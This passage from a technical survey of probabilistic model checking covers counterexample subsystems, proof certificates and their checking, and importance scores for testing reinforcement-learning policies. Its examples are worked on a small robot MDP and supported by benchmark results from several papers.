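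A switch at 0 forces the state's number to 0, which removes the state. The best solution has two switches on. In the certificate for the maximal probability, the numbers can exceed 1, as the 1.6 for "fast" does, so the condition becomes y(s, a) ≤ K · σ(s) with a large enough constant K.

The solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. For the robot, it gets 0.1 for the depot, 0.125 for the corridor and 0 for the hall, which sum to 0.225. Any actual subsystem must therefore have at least one state, which is a correct but weak bound. The solver then fixes one switch at 0 and at 1, solves both cases, and repeats this with the other switches, dropping every case whose bound is no better than the best solution so far.

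In *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015) found that solvers often reach a good solution quickly, then spend most of their time trying to prove that no smaller one exists. Wimmer and colleagues add conditions that the best solutions already meet, such as requiring a selected action to lead to the target or to another state with a selected action. For the robot, requiring the depot and at least one of its neighbours would immediately raise the bound from 0.225 to 2.

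The problem remains hard in general despite such improvements. Funke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a subsystem with at most k states exists is NP-complete even for Markov chains without loops, where the probability itself is simple to compute. Their proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a network contains a given number of points that are all linked to one another. They build a chain with a state for every point and every link, and each point's state leads to the states of its links. A link's state can receive probability from both ends only if the subsystem keeps both points. For a suitable probability threshold and subsystem size, a subsystem reaches the threshold only if its points are all linked to one another.

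How much a state contributes depends on which other states are included, so picking the most promising state first doesn't guarantee the best subsystem. If the chain is a tree, each state has only one predecessor, and an algorithm can find the best subsystem by working up from the leaves. For each state and each size, it records the highest probability a subsystem of that size can achieve.

For other large models, the *quotient-sum heuristic* uses no switches. It first minimises the unweighted sum of the certificate's numbers, then solves the problem again with each number weighted by 1 divided by its previous value. Small numbers get large weights, which tends to push them to zero. In the robot example, the first round already gives the hall a zero. The heuristic doesn't always find the smallest subsystem. In a small worked example by Jantsch and colleagues, three rounds all returned the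 same five-state subsystem, although a smaller one existed.

### How small and how fast

Wimmer and colleagues list subsystem sizes for several communication protocols. An asterisk marks the best result found within ten minutes, which may not be the smallest possible subsystem.

| Model and target | States | Maximal probability | Limit | States in subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wireless network, one collision | 28,597 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
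| wireless network, two collisions | 28,598 | 0.183 | 0.1 | 121\* |
| shared coin, the processes agree on 0 | 784 | 0.520 | 0.4 | 83\* |
| FireWire, leader elected, shortest delay | 1,743 | 1 | 0.5 | 412 |
| FireWire, leader elected, longest delay | 33,425 | 1 | 0.5 | 412\* |
| shared channel, all messages delivered before the worst collision | 1,038 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 540 |

Model size is a poor predictor of subsystem size. When the property concerns a second collision instead of a first, the wireless model gains only one state, but its subsystem grows from 7 states to 121. The FireWire model grows nineteenfold between the two rows, but its subsystem stays at 412 states. The shared channel has the smallest reduction, with more than half of the model still needed.

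SWITSS, a tool by Jantsch and colleagues, offers both the exact method and the heuristic, and handles maximal and minimal probabilities. It draws the subsystem as a graph and provides an accompanying certificate that a separate module can check. The table gives the longest time that five rounds of the heuristic took across all the limits they tried, excluding model preparation.

| Model | States | Longest time for five rounds |
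|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol (MDP) | 786 | 3.5 s |
| Crowds, anonymous browsing (Markov chain) | 27,849 | 191.6 s |
| File transfer (Markov chain) | 31,749 | 366.1 s |
| Shared channel (MDP) | 66,720 | 512.7 s |

The exact method reached its 20-minute time limit on all four models, even the one with 786 states, so nobody knows how much larger the heuristic's results are than the smallest possible. On smaller models, where a comparison was possible, Jantsch and colleagues judge that the heuristic performs well.

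Funke and colleagues compared an earlier version of the heuristic with COMICS, a tool for Markov chains that grows a subsystem path by path. COMICS can search globally for the next most probable path to the target, or locally for short, probable paths that extend the current subsystem. It recomputes the subsystem's probability after each addition, so its running time rises with the limit, while the heuristic's does not depend on it. On a file-transfer model with 15,875 states, the local search reported an error at limits of 0.000021 and above, and the global search ran out of memory at 0.000026. The heuristic needed less than 200 megabytes throughout. Minimal and maximal probabilities coincide in a Markov chain, so the heuristic can start from the certificates for either. On each model, one of these two starting points beat COMICS, but the better one differed between Crowds and file transfer.

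The solvers calculate with limited precision, so SWITSS lets the user set a tolerance for small violations of a certificate's inequalities. A certificate that passes only with this tolerance is not a strict mathematical proof. Funke and colleagues rechecked their subsystems with PRISM and found deviations in fewer than 0.5% of cases, all below 0.00000001, which hardly matters for debugging.

### Why claims about every policy need more states

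A subsystem for the *maximal* probability has to support only one policy, so it can leave out everything that policy does not need. For the *minimal* probability, the subsystem has to work for every policy, including one chosen to reach the missing states.

Suppose we want to prove that every policy delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.8. Without the hall, a policy that chooses "hall" in the depot never delivers within the subsystem, so the minimum probability drops to 0. Without the corridor, a policy that chooses "corridor" delivers only if it ends up in the hall by accident, which has probability 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.19. The depot and the hall are therefore enough to prove lower bounds up to 0.19, but any higher bound, including 0.8, requires the whole model.

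Funke and colleagues saw the same pattern in their MDP benchmarks, where every policy reaches the target with probability 1. As the limit approached 1, the subsystems for the minimal probability grew towards the full model. At exactly 1, the subsystem must be the full model, because for each state some policy visits it with positive probability, and removing the state would lower that policy's probability of reaching the target below 1. Subsystems for the maximal probability could stay much smaller even at high limits. There is therefore often a compact explanation of why a system can go wrong even when there is none of why a system always goes right.

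### Several requirements at once

A verdict may also concern more than one probability. Suppose an assessor asks whether a single policy can have both a crash probability of at least 0.08 in the corridor and one of at least 0.02 in the hall. Always choosing "corridor" and then "fast" gives 0.16 and 0.01, and always choosing "hall" gives 0 and 0.05, so neither policy meets both thresholds. A policy that chooses "corridor" with probability 0.6 and "hall" otherwise, and always drives fast in the corridor, meets both with 0.096 and 0.026.

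The certificate for some policy extends to this case with one additional condition per requirement. The numbers are 0.6 for depot/"corridor", 0.4 for depot/"hall", 0.96 for corridor/"fast" and 0.52 for the hall's only action. Departures again match arrivals, and the two crash probabilities are 0.96 · 0.1 = 0.096 and 0.52 · 0.05 = 0.026. Among the lists of numbers that meet all the conditions, the one with the fewest non-zero states gives the smallest subsystem. In this example, that subsystem includes all three states.

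Two separate subsystems cannot replace a joint one. The subsystem with the depot and the corridor shows that some policy crashes in the corridor with probability at least 0.15, and the subsystem with the depot and the hall shows that some policy crashes in the hall with probability at least 0.04. But no single policy does both, because sending more runs to one place leaves fewer for the other.

### Pointing to commands instead of states

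Engineers rarely write a model state by state. In PRISM's modelling language they write *guarded commands*, each with a condition and a set of possible updates with their probabilities. The robot's "fast" action could look like this:

`[fast] place=corridor -> 0.1:(place'=crash) + 0.5:(place'=corridor) + 0.4:(place'=done)`

One command can generate thousands of transitions, and an engineer can't tell from a state in a subsystem which line to edit. Wimmer and colleagues argue that even much-reduced subsystems are often too large for manual debugging, and look for the smallest set of *commands* that breaks the limit. The optimisation is the same except that each switch belongs to a command, and a transition is kept only if all the commands that produce it are switched on. This problem is also NP-complete.

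For the robot and a limit of 0.1, the smallest set consists of the depot's "corridor" command and the corridor's "fast" command. A second pass can remove individual updates, in this case the robot's move to the hall and its successful deliveries. The 0.5 chance of staying in the corridor must remain, because a single attempt gives a probability of only 0.08. The same method can also minimise the number of components or the range of values a variable takes.

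A set of commands can be much smaller than a set of states. The shared-channel model that needed 540 states has only 34 commands, so no command set for it can be larger than that. The wireless model with 96,419 states has 78 commands, of which 14 are relevant to the first collision.

As a test, Wimmer and colleagues planted an error in the shared-coin protocol, in which processes toss coins and move a shared counter up or down until it passes a boundary. They changed the probability of tossing 0 from 0.5 to 0.8, which raised the maximal probability of agreeing on 0 from 0.5556 to 0.9999. The smallest set of commands that still exceeded a limit of 0.5 left out the command that increases the counter. They take this as a hint that the coin toss is at fault, since the bad outcome no longer needs the counter to increase. But the correct protocol also exceeds 0.5, so a developer would have to see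 the smallest command set for that version too before concluding that the coin toss is at fault.

Any repair must change at least one command in the command set, because if all of the set's commands stay the same, they break the limit by themselves, whatever happens to the others.

### Shortcuts that keep the exact probability

A subsystem discards some of the probability, but a Markov chain can also be shrunk without changing the probability of the property being checked. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) does this by replacing a sequence of steps with a single step when the two are equivalent with respect to the property.

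For the robot's hall, this works like the path abstraction in the previous section. Two direct transitions from the depot replace the hall, one to crash (0.01) and one to done (0.19), and the crash probability remains exactly 0.17. The corridor stays because the algorithm does not replace states that lead back to themselves.

The method translates a more complicated property into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels on a run's transitions and tracks what matters about the run so far. Two sequences of labels are interchangeable if they take the automaton to the same position from every starting position, provided that no important position occurs only between the start and the end. The method can remove a state once shortcuts have replaced all its incoming transitions.

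In one benchmark, a chain of 102 states, most of them in two long groups, shrank to five. In the five-state version, a reader can see that a run usually stays in its group, occasionally moves to the other, and very rarely ends. Matsumoto and colleagues call this version much easier for humans to interpret, but in their experiments they measured only running time and model size.

The reduction is also unusually large among the benchmarks. A file-transfer model went from 5,192 states to 3,469, and a model of a fault-tolerant circuit went from 18.8 million to 7.9 million. The smaller circuit model takes half as long to check but is still too large to read. The method works only on Markov chains, so applying it to an MDP requires fixing a policy first. The reduced chain is valid only for the property that guided the reduction. For example, a chain that leaves out the hall can't be used to calculate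 how often the robot passes through it.

### Does smaller mean easier to understand?

The number of states is convenient to minimise, but readers also have to follow the transitions. In Matsumoto and colleagues' leader-election benchmark, removing 17 states increased the transitions in the chain that Storm had to analyse from 5,268 to 132,103. When a state has many incoming and outgoing transitions, removing it requires a separate transition for each combination of the two.

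A subsystem with fewer states can also involve more parts of the model. In the worked example by Jantsch and colleagues, the model has two branches, and colours mark parts that might interest the user. For a limit of 0.3, the smallest subsystem runs through the upper branch and includes two colours. The subsystem through the lower branch needs one more state but includes only one colour. If the colours stand for components that different teams maintain, the larger subsystem is probably the better explanation, since only one team has to read it. SWITSS can minimise the number of colours instead of the number of states, but the user has to decide what the colours represent.

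The smallest subsystem may also change completely with the limit. When Jantsch and colleagues raised the limit in this example from 0.1 to 0.3, the smallest subsystem moved to a different branch. A developer and an assessor who use different limits could therefore discuss different parts of the same model. The heuristic also sometimes returns a larger subsystem for a lower limit, even though the smaller one it found for the higher limit would also be enough.

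Even for a single limit, there can be several smallest subsystems. Suppose a regulator sets the robot's limit at 0.04 and asks whether some policy breaks it. Two subsystems, each with two states, are enough to show that one does. The depot and the corridor give a crash probability of 0.16, and the depot and the hall give 0.05. Wimmer and colleagues break such ties by adding a small term to the optimisation that favours higher probability, which would select the subsystem with the corridor here. A developer who sees only that subsystem might close the corridor and expect the robot to pass, but the policy that chooses "hall" would still crash with probability 0.05.

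## Showing why a property holds and checking the proof

An assessor who limits the robot's crash probability to 0.2 needs proof that every policy stays within that limit. A list of crash paths cannot prove this, because it gives only a lower bound on the crash probability, and unlisted paths could add more. For one fixed policy, a list of successful deliveries with a total probability of at least 0.8 would be enough, since it leaves at most 0.2 for crashes. But each policy would need its own list, and some policies that meet the limit have no such list. For example, a policy that waits in the corridor forever rarely crashes, but it delivers too rarely for its successful paths to total 0.8.

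### One upper bound per state

The proof that works gives each state one number that none of its actions can exceed. An action's value is the weighted average of the next states' numbers, with crash counting as 1 and done as 0. For the robot, the maximal probabilities from the first section pass:

| State | Action | Value of the action | State's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | "corridor" | 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.17 | 0.17 |
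| depot | "hall" | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| corridor | "fast" | 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| corridor | "slow" | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| hall | only one action | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These five checks cover every policy, which we can show by induction on the number of moves. Within zero moves, the robot has crashed only if it started in the crash state, so each state's number is at least the probability of crashing from that state. Suppose this also holds for n moves. Whatever action the policy picks first, the probability of crashing within n + 1 moves is at most that action's value in the table, which is at most the state's number. If the policy chooses between actions at random, the probability is at most an average of these values, which is also no higher than the state's number. The numbers are therefore upper bounds for any number of moves. The depot's number is 0.17, so every policy respects the limit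 of 0.2.

The argument does not assume that runs end. If the robot also had the "wait" action, its value in the corridor would be 0.2, which passes the check.

The numbers need not be exact. Giving 0.2 to all three states also passes the check and proves the same limit. But raising only one number can break the proof. If the hall's number rises to 0.2 and the others stay the same, the depot's "corridor" action has the value 0.2, which exceeds the depot's number, 0.17.

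### Why lower bounds need a second number

Reversing the inequality does not give a valid test for lower bounds. With the "wait" action, values of 1 for the corridor and 0.8 for the depot can pass the reversed test, as in the previous section, even though no policy crashes with probability above 0.17. The argument by counting moves fails at its first step because the corridor's crash probability within zero moves is 0, which is less than 1.

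Farkas certificates avoid this problem by requiring a model without such loops. Chatterjee and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a *rank* to each state, a whole number or infinity that limits how far the state can be from the target. To prove that *some* policy crashes with at least a given probability, the certificate must meet three conditions:

- Each state's number is at most the value of one of its actions.
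- The target has rank 0. Any other state with a finite rank has an action that meets the first condition and can lead to a state of lower rank.
- A state with infinite rank has the number 0, unless it is a target.

For the robot with "wait", this certificate proves that the maximal crash probability is at least 0.17:

| State | Number | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| depot | 0.17 | 2 |
| corridor | 0.2 | 1 |
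| hall | 0.05 | 1 |
| crash | 1 | 0 |
| done | 0 | infinite |

The corridor can have rank 1 because "fast" has the value 0.2 and can lead directly to the crash. If the corridor's number were 1, only "wait" would have a high enough value, and waiting never leads to a lower rank. The corridor's rank would then have to be infinite, which requires its number to be 0, so the checker would reject the certificate.

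The ranks also describe a policy that, in each state, takes the action that can lead to a lower rank. Under this policy, every state with a positive number has some chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of moves. The robot therefore stays among these states forever with probability 0, and a loop alone cannot justify a positive number.

A lower bound that holds for *every* policy requires each action to have a high enough value and to be able to lead to a state of lower rank. Without "wait", the numbers 0.83 for the depot, 0.8 for the corridor and 0.95 for the hall prove that every policy delivers with probability at least 0.83. With "wait", the corridor's rank becomes infinite and its number drops to 0. The depot's number falls to 0.19, which is the delivery probability of the policy that waits forever.

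Chatterjee and colleagues prove that such certificates exist for all true bounds of this kind in any finite MDP, and give similar certificates for expected costs. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers combinations of requirements on long-run behaviour, such as returning to a charging station again and again.

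### How stopping too early gives a wrong verdict

Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a set threshold in one round, but the values may still be far from the true ones. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives an example in which a threshold of 0.05 stops the calculation at 0.42, although the true probability is 0.5.

The error can be much larger when a model changes state slowly. Suppose each "fast" attempt crashes with probability 0.001, delivers with probability 0.004 and otherwise leaves the robot in the corridor. One in five of the attempts that end the run ends in a crash, so the policy under test still has a crash probability of 0.17. But with a threshold of 0.01, value iteration stops after three rounds and returns 0.012, so the policy appears to meet a limit of 0.1 that it exceeds. A threshold of one in a million would be small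 enough for this model, but no single threshold works for every model.

*Interval iteration* prevents this error by running a second calculation that starts at 1 and works down. After the same three rounds, the upper value for the depot is still 0.80, so the true probability could be anywhere between 0.012 and 0.80. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) has the model checker return "unknown" when the bounds are too far apart to decide, as they are here. Interval iteration must first merge loops such as "wait", because otherwise the corridor's upper value would never fall below 1.

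Hartmanns and Kaminski instead guess an upper bound slightly above the value ordinary value iteration has reached, then apply the equations once more to the guess. If no state's value rises, the guess passes the upper-bound test from the robot example. In their example, the first guess for the initial state is 0.47, which fails because it rises to 0.476. After more rounds, a guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519 and is confirmed.

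### Rounding, and the cost of a certificate

Even a sound method can fail because of rounding. In the standard 64-bit number format, 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.05 comes out as 0.17000000000000004. A program that compared this with a limit of exactly 0.17 would report a false violation. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore check certificates with exact fractions, even when a faster, inexact calculation produced them.

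They added certificate generation to Storm and tested it on 447 problems, 366 of them from a standard benchmark collection. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. *Safe rounding* always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *Smoothing* mixes each new value with part of the old one, which makes the inequalities less vulnerable to rounding. Chatterjee and colleagues report these results:

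| Method | Valid certificates | Invalid certificates | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| interval iteration | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| interval iteration, smoothing (90% old value) | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| interval iteration, safe rounding and smoothing (5% old value) | 338 | 44 | 65 |

A certificate fails if a single number violates its inequality, even in the last digit, so the 225 invalid certificates don't mean that 225 verdicts were wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues think rounding probably caused the failures. Checking exposed bugs in their own code while they were building it into Storm, but their experiments didn't show any published benchmark result to be wrong. The first and last methods together certified 396 of the 447 problems.

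Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as exact policy iteration alone, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually exceeded the time limit.

### Checking the checker

A certificate lets users rely on a much simpler program instead of the model checker, but that program could also contain errors. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and generated an independent certificate checker from the verified algorithms. The checker usually finishes within 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, and spends much of that time reading the files. For exact policy iteration that already produces a certificate, adding this check roughly doubles the running time and causes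 some additional problems to run out of time or memory.

The proofs do not cover the code that reads the files or turns a model description into an MDP. If that translation dropped the robot's "fast" action, the checker could correctly confirm that every policy in the resulting MDP crashes with probability at most 0.05, but the result would not cover policies that use "fast".

The alternative is to verify the model checker itself. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, point to errors that ordinary review had missed. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects only one of the 78 models in the benchmark collection, and the model checker mcsta never finishes calculating expected rewards on some inputs. They proved an implementation of interval iteration correct,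 including its rounding, and built it into mcsta. On 49 problems with between 1 million and 100 million states, it was about as fast as the unverified versions.

Its guarantee also depends on unverified code that prepares the model. *Artifact to the paper "A Fast and Verified Probabilistic Model Checking Pipeline…"* (Kohlen, 2025) provides a version that also verifies part of this preparation for minimal probabilities.

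A verified model checker helps an assessor only if the developer used it or the assessor repeats the whole calculation with it. With a certificate, the developer can use any software, even software that changes every week, and the assessor needs only the model, the certificate and the certificate checker.

### Whether the model matches the world

A valid certificate shows that the verdict is correct for the model the checker read, but it cannot show that a real robot crashes in one "fast" attempt out of ten. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that algorithms of this kind assume a fully known MDP, and that other approaches use learning and statistical tests when the system is not known in advance.

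The simplest test for the robot is to count crashes. Suppose engineers record 400 "fast" attempts and 40 crash. The estimated crash probability is 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.13. If the true probability were 0.13 and the robot still stayed in the corridor half the time, the corridor's value would be 0.26 and the depot's 0.218, which breaks the limit of 0.2. The certificate for 0.17 would still be valid, but the engineers could not justify relying on it from these data.

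With 2,000 attempts and the same crash rate, the interval narrows to about 0.087 to 0.113. The engineers can then put the pessimistic value, 0.113, into the model and certify that version. The values 0.194, 0.23 and 0.05 for the depot, the corridor and the hall pass every check, so the limit holds even at the upper end of the interval. A full analysis would treat the other probabilities the same way.

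Counting outcomes tests the model's probabilities but not its choice of states. The model assumes that a third "fast" attempt is as dangerous as the first, which would be false if the robot lost its bearings after each failure. Engineers can test this by comparing crash rates for first and later attempts. They can also compare the crash rate over complete trips with 0.17, but this tests the model only for the policy used on those trips. A claim about every policy also depends on actions the robot never takes under that policy. If the model leaves out an event, such as a person stepping into the corridor, a confidence interval for "fast" will not account for it unless it occurs during the recorded attempts.

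### How much a certificate explains

Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish certificates, which let someone validate the result, from witnesses, such as policies or subsystems, which give diagnostic information. This distinction seems right for large models, where a certificate can contain a million numbers, too many for a person to read. Learning that a program accepted them gives a person good reason to believe the result but doesn't explain why it holds.

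An assessor can still use a certificate to answer a specific question. If the question is what happens when the robot hurries in the corridor, the answer is the inequality 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 ≤ 0.2. There is a similar inequality for every action in every state, however large the model is. But each inequality uses the values of neighbouring states, so the assessor has to either trace those values further or trust the checker for the rest.

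An action that exactly reaches its state's number in a certificate is not necessarily dangerous. In the robot's first certificate, these actions include "corridor" and "fast", which do produce the worst case. In the certificate with 0.2 everywhere, they also include the depot's "hall" action, even though the robot has no safer option. Both certificates prove the limit of 0.2, and the second is easier to remember because it limits the crash probability to at most 0.2 wherever the robot is before the run ends. Finding out which decisions matter requires the exact probabilities and a definition of what it means to matter.

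## Scoring states and inputs by how much they matter

An importance score is a number assigned to each state, decision or input so that a developer facing thousands of them knows where to look first. Researchers have defined these scores in several ways, and the definitions give different results even for the robot. The robot's policy under test picks "corridor" in the depot and "fast" in the corridor.

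### Which states failing runs pass through

Brázdil and colleagues (2015) score a state by the probability that a run visits it, given that the run reaches the target. They use the scores to choose which decisions a small decision tree has to reproduce. Of the robot's crash probability of 0.17, the corridor accounts for 0.16 and the hall for 0.01, so the scores are:

importance(corridor) = 0.16 / 0.17 ≈ 0.94

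importance(hall) = 0.01 / 0.17 ≈ 0.06

The score limits what a local repair can achieve. A change to the hall affects only the runs that visit it, so making the hall perfectly safe would still leave a crash probability of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a perfectly safe corridor.

A high score doesn't mean the policy made a mistake in that state. The depot scores 1 because every run starts there. If the policy drove slowly in the corridor, no other policy would crash less often, but the corridor would still score 0.8, because 80% of runs go through it and it would be exactly as dangerous as the hall.

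### The gap between the best and the worst action

To find the states where the choice itself matters, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, compare the actions available in each state. For each action, they compute the probability of staying safe if the policy takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A state's score is the difference between its best and its worst action. The difference is the same if we calculate with crash probabilities:

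corridor, "slow": 0.05

corridor, "fast": 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.125

depot, "corridor": 0.8 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.05

depot, "hall": 0.05

The corridor scores 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075 and the depot scores 0. The value for "fast" is lower than the 0.2 from the first section because the robot now slows down if its first attempt leaves it in the corridor.

Switching the depot's decision to "hall" would by itself lower the crash probability of the policy under test to 0.05. The depot scores 0 only because the definition assumes that the robot will drive slowly once it is in the corridor, and this policy doesn't, so a developer might wrongly conclude from the 0 that the depot's decision is harmless.

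If we now fix the corridor's action to "fast", as in the policy under test, the depot's "corridor" action has the value 0.17 and "hall" still has 0.05. The depot's score therefore rises from 0 to 0.12, although the depot itself is unchanged. If we instead assumed that the policy under test makes all later decisions, the corridor would score 0.15 and the depot 0.12 from the start.

Any score of this kind depends on an assumption about the rest of the policy, and a developer needs to know that assumption before comparing two states.

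### Testing a policy where its choices matter most

Pranger and colleagues use the gap to decide where to test a policy from deep reinforcement learning. A tester learns such a policy's decisions only by giving the network a state and seeing which action it picks. The method needs an MDP, a safety requirement and a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. Each round has five steps:

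1. The algorithm computes each state's highest and lowest probability of staying safe, over all policies that agree with the answers so far. These are the *optimistic* and *pessimistic* estimates.
2. A state passes if its pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, and fails if even its optimistic estimate falls short.
3. The algorithm ranks the states by the gap between their actions.
4. It queries the policy in the highest-ranked states.
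5. It deletes the actions that the policy did not choose there, and the next round starts with this restricted model.

The algorithm stops when the two estimates are nearly equal in every state, or when the tester's budget runs out. It always terminates, because once the policy's action is known in every state, the model becomes a Markov chain, in which the estimates are equal.

For the robot, we can set the limit at 0.1 and allow one query per round. The table again shows crash probabilities, with the optimistic estimate first.

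| Round | Depot | Corridor | Largest gap | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.2 | corridor, 0.075 | "fast" |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.2 | depot, 0.12 | "corridor" |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.2 | none | |

The hall passes in the first round without a query, because it offers no choice and its crash probability is 0.05. The corridor fails in the second round and the depot in the third. If the first query had shown that the policy chooses "slow", both estimates would have become 0.05 everywhere, and the algorithm would have ended the test early, passing the policy without querying the depot. A pessimistic estimate that meets the requirement proves that the policy meets it in the given model, since the estimate covers the worst possible behaviour in every state that the tester has not queried.

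Pranger and colleagues call their test-case selection optimal because the algorithm always queries the states ranked most critical. This doesn't guarantee the fewest queries for a particular question. Suppose another policy chooses "hall" in the depot and "fast" in the corridor, and the assessor only wants a verdict for the depot. One query in the depot would be enough, but the algorithm first queries the corridor, which this robot never enters. The gap ignores how often a run reaches a state, which makes sense for a method meant to give a verdict for every state in the model.

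### How many queries the ranking saves

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid while avoiding lava with probability 1. Tiles next to the lava were slippery. The agent's position and orientation gave 196 states. For a policy trained from a single starting position, the algorithm classified all the states after 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. The same procedure with randomly chosen queries had to query almost every state and took 26 seconds instead of 12. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, passed after one round in every state where safety was possible.

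The drone model was larger, with 25,517 states. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay inside a boundary with probability at least 0.95. Pranger and colleagues tested five policies, each for a different wind strength. The three policies for weaker wind were safe wherever safety was possible. Although designed to be safe, the other two failed in 15 and 775 states from which a better policy would have been safe. The ranking made the complete analysis 1.7 to 7 times faster, depending on the wind.

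Pranger and colleagues also ran the drone policies from random states, with a budget of 50,000 queries. The two faulty policies had on average 613 and 1,120 failed runs. A failed run alone doesn't show whether the policy chose badly or started in a position from which no policy could have been safe. A developer can use the model to distinguish the two cases and, for the policy with 15 bad states, to tell whether the repair needed is small or large.

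The method also works for performance. On a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states, a driving policy had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without entering one-way streets from the wrong end. The ranking put the crossings first, and queries there found several wrong turns. For a second policy, which drove optimally from every state, the ranking saved no time.

### What clustering gives up

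Even a good ranking leaves too many queries when a model has millions of states. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped the states whose gap exceeded 0.8 into clusters of similar states. They tested a random 20% of each cluster by letting the policy play from each sampled state for a number of steps. They counted a whole cluster as unsafe if any tested state in it failed, and as safe otherwise.

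With clusters of 25 states on average, the method needed about a fifth of the tests and took 86 minutes instead of 127. Larger clusters were less efficient because one failure marks more states as unsafe. The unsafe regions were therefore too big, and the algorithm ran more tests around them in later rounds. The results showed that the policy avoids collisions unless it starts too close to an obstacle.

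Clustering gives up the guarantee, because a cluster can pass even though the policy fails in one of its untested states. If five states in a cluster of 25 are tested, the tests miss a single bad state with probability 0.8. If there are five bad states, they miss all of them with probability 0.29. Clustering also assumes that the policy acts alike in similar states, which is reasonable for many networks but which a tester would want to check. Clustering would be a poor choice for finding errors as rare as the 15 bad states in the drone model.

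### Comparing runs with and without a decision

Computing the gap requires a model of every state. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) requires only a simulator. It adapts *spectrum-based fault localisation*, a debugging technique that runs a program on many tests and finds the lines that run more often in failing tests than in passing ones.

The tester first chooses a *default action* for the policy, such as repeating the previous action. In each simulated run, the method replaces the policy's decision with the default in a random subset of the states the run visits. It then counts, for each state, how often runs succeeded and failed with the policy's own decision and with the default.

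We can apply this to the robot with "hall" and "slow" as defaults and a 50% chance of replacing each decision. A thousand runs would give these counts on average:

| State | Own decision: crash | Own decision: no crash | Default: crash | Default: no crash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot | 55 | 445 | 25 | 475 | 0.275 |
| corridor | 40 | 160 | 10 | 190 | 0.4 |

The score is the Ochiai measure, one of four formulas that Pouget and colleagues use. It considers only runs that visited the state. It divides the number of those runs that kept the policy's decision and crashed by the square root of the product of the number that crashed and the number that kept the policy's decision. For the corridor, this gives 40 / √(50 · 200) = 0.4.

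The same formula gives the hall a score of about 0.16, although the robot has nothing to decide there. A score above zero therefore does not show that a decision has any effect, and only the order of the scores is informative. The scores also depend on the default. If the default in the corridor were "fast", replacing the policy's decision with it would change nothing, so the comparison would not show that hurrying is dangerous.

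### Keeping only the top-ranked decisions

Pouget and colleagues look for the decisions that a policy needs to earn its reward. Since they cannot compute the true ranking for large problems, they test the scores indirectly. They keep the policy's decisions in the top-ranked states, use the default action everywhere else, and measure how many decisions they must keep for this pruned policy to earn 90% of the original reward. In all the results below, the default is to repeat the previous action.

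| Environment | States restored, by score | States restored, at random | Steps that follow the original policy, by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (finding a way through a wall) | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 100% | 99% |

The scores clearly beat a random order, though the comparison somewhat favours them because Pouget and colleagues take the best of the four formulas at each point. The last column shows that pruning simplifies the policy much less in Space Invaders than in CartPole. In Space Invaders, the pruned policy keeps 30% of the decisions, but these occur so often that it still follows the original policy in 93% of its steps. In CartPole, the pruned policy takes the default in nearly four steps out of five.

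In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policy never recovered 90% of the reward, even with every ranked decision restored. The simulated runs had missed many states that the policy later met, and in those states it could only use the default. Pouget and colleagues keep the number of states manageable by shrinking each screen to a grey image of 18 by 14 pixels and treating screens that then look the same as one state. A better simplification can help. In Breakout, replacing the image with the coordinates of the ball and the paddle reduced the share of steps that needed the original policy from 54% to 41%.

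In one of their smaller results, they ranked the decisions of a good CartPole policy and compared it with a poor one. The two policies agreed on 80% of the actions in the top 10% of states, and most of their differences were further down the ranking. Training had apparently taught both policies the most important decisions first. A ranking based on a good policy shows which decisions success depends on, but a poor policy may already get most of those right, so debugging it from the top of the list could miss many of its mistakes.

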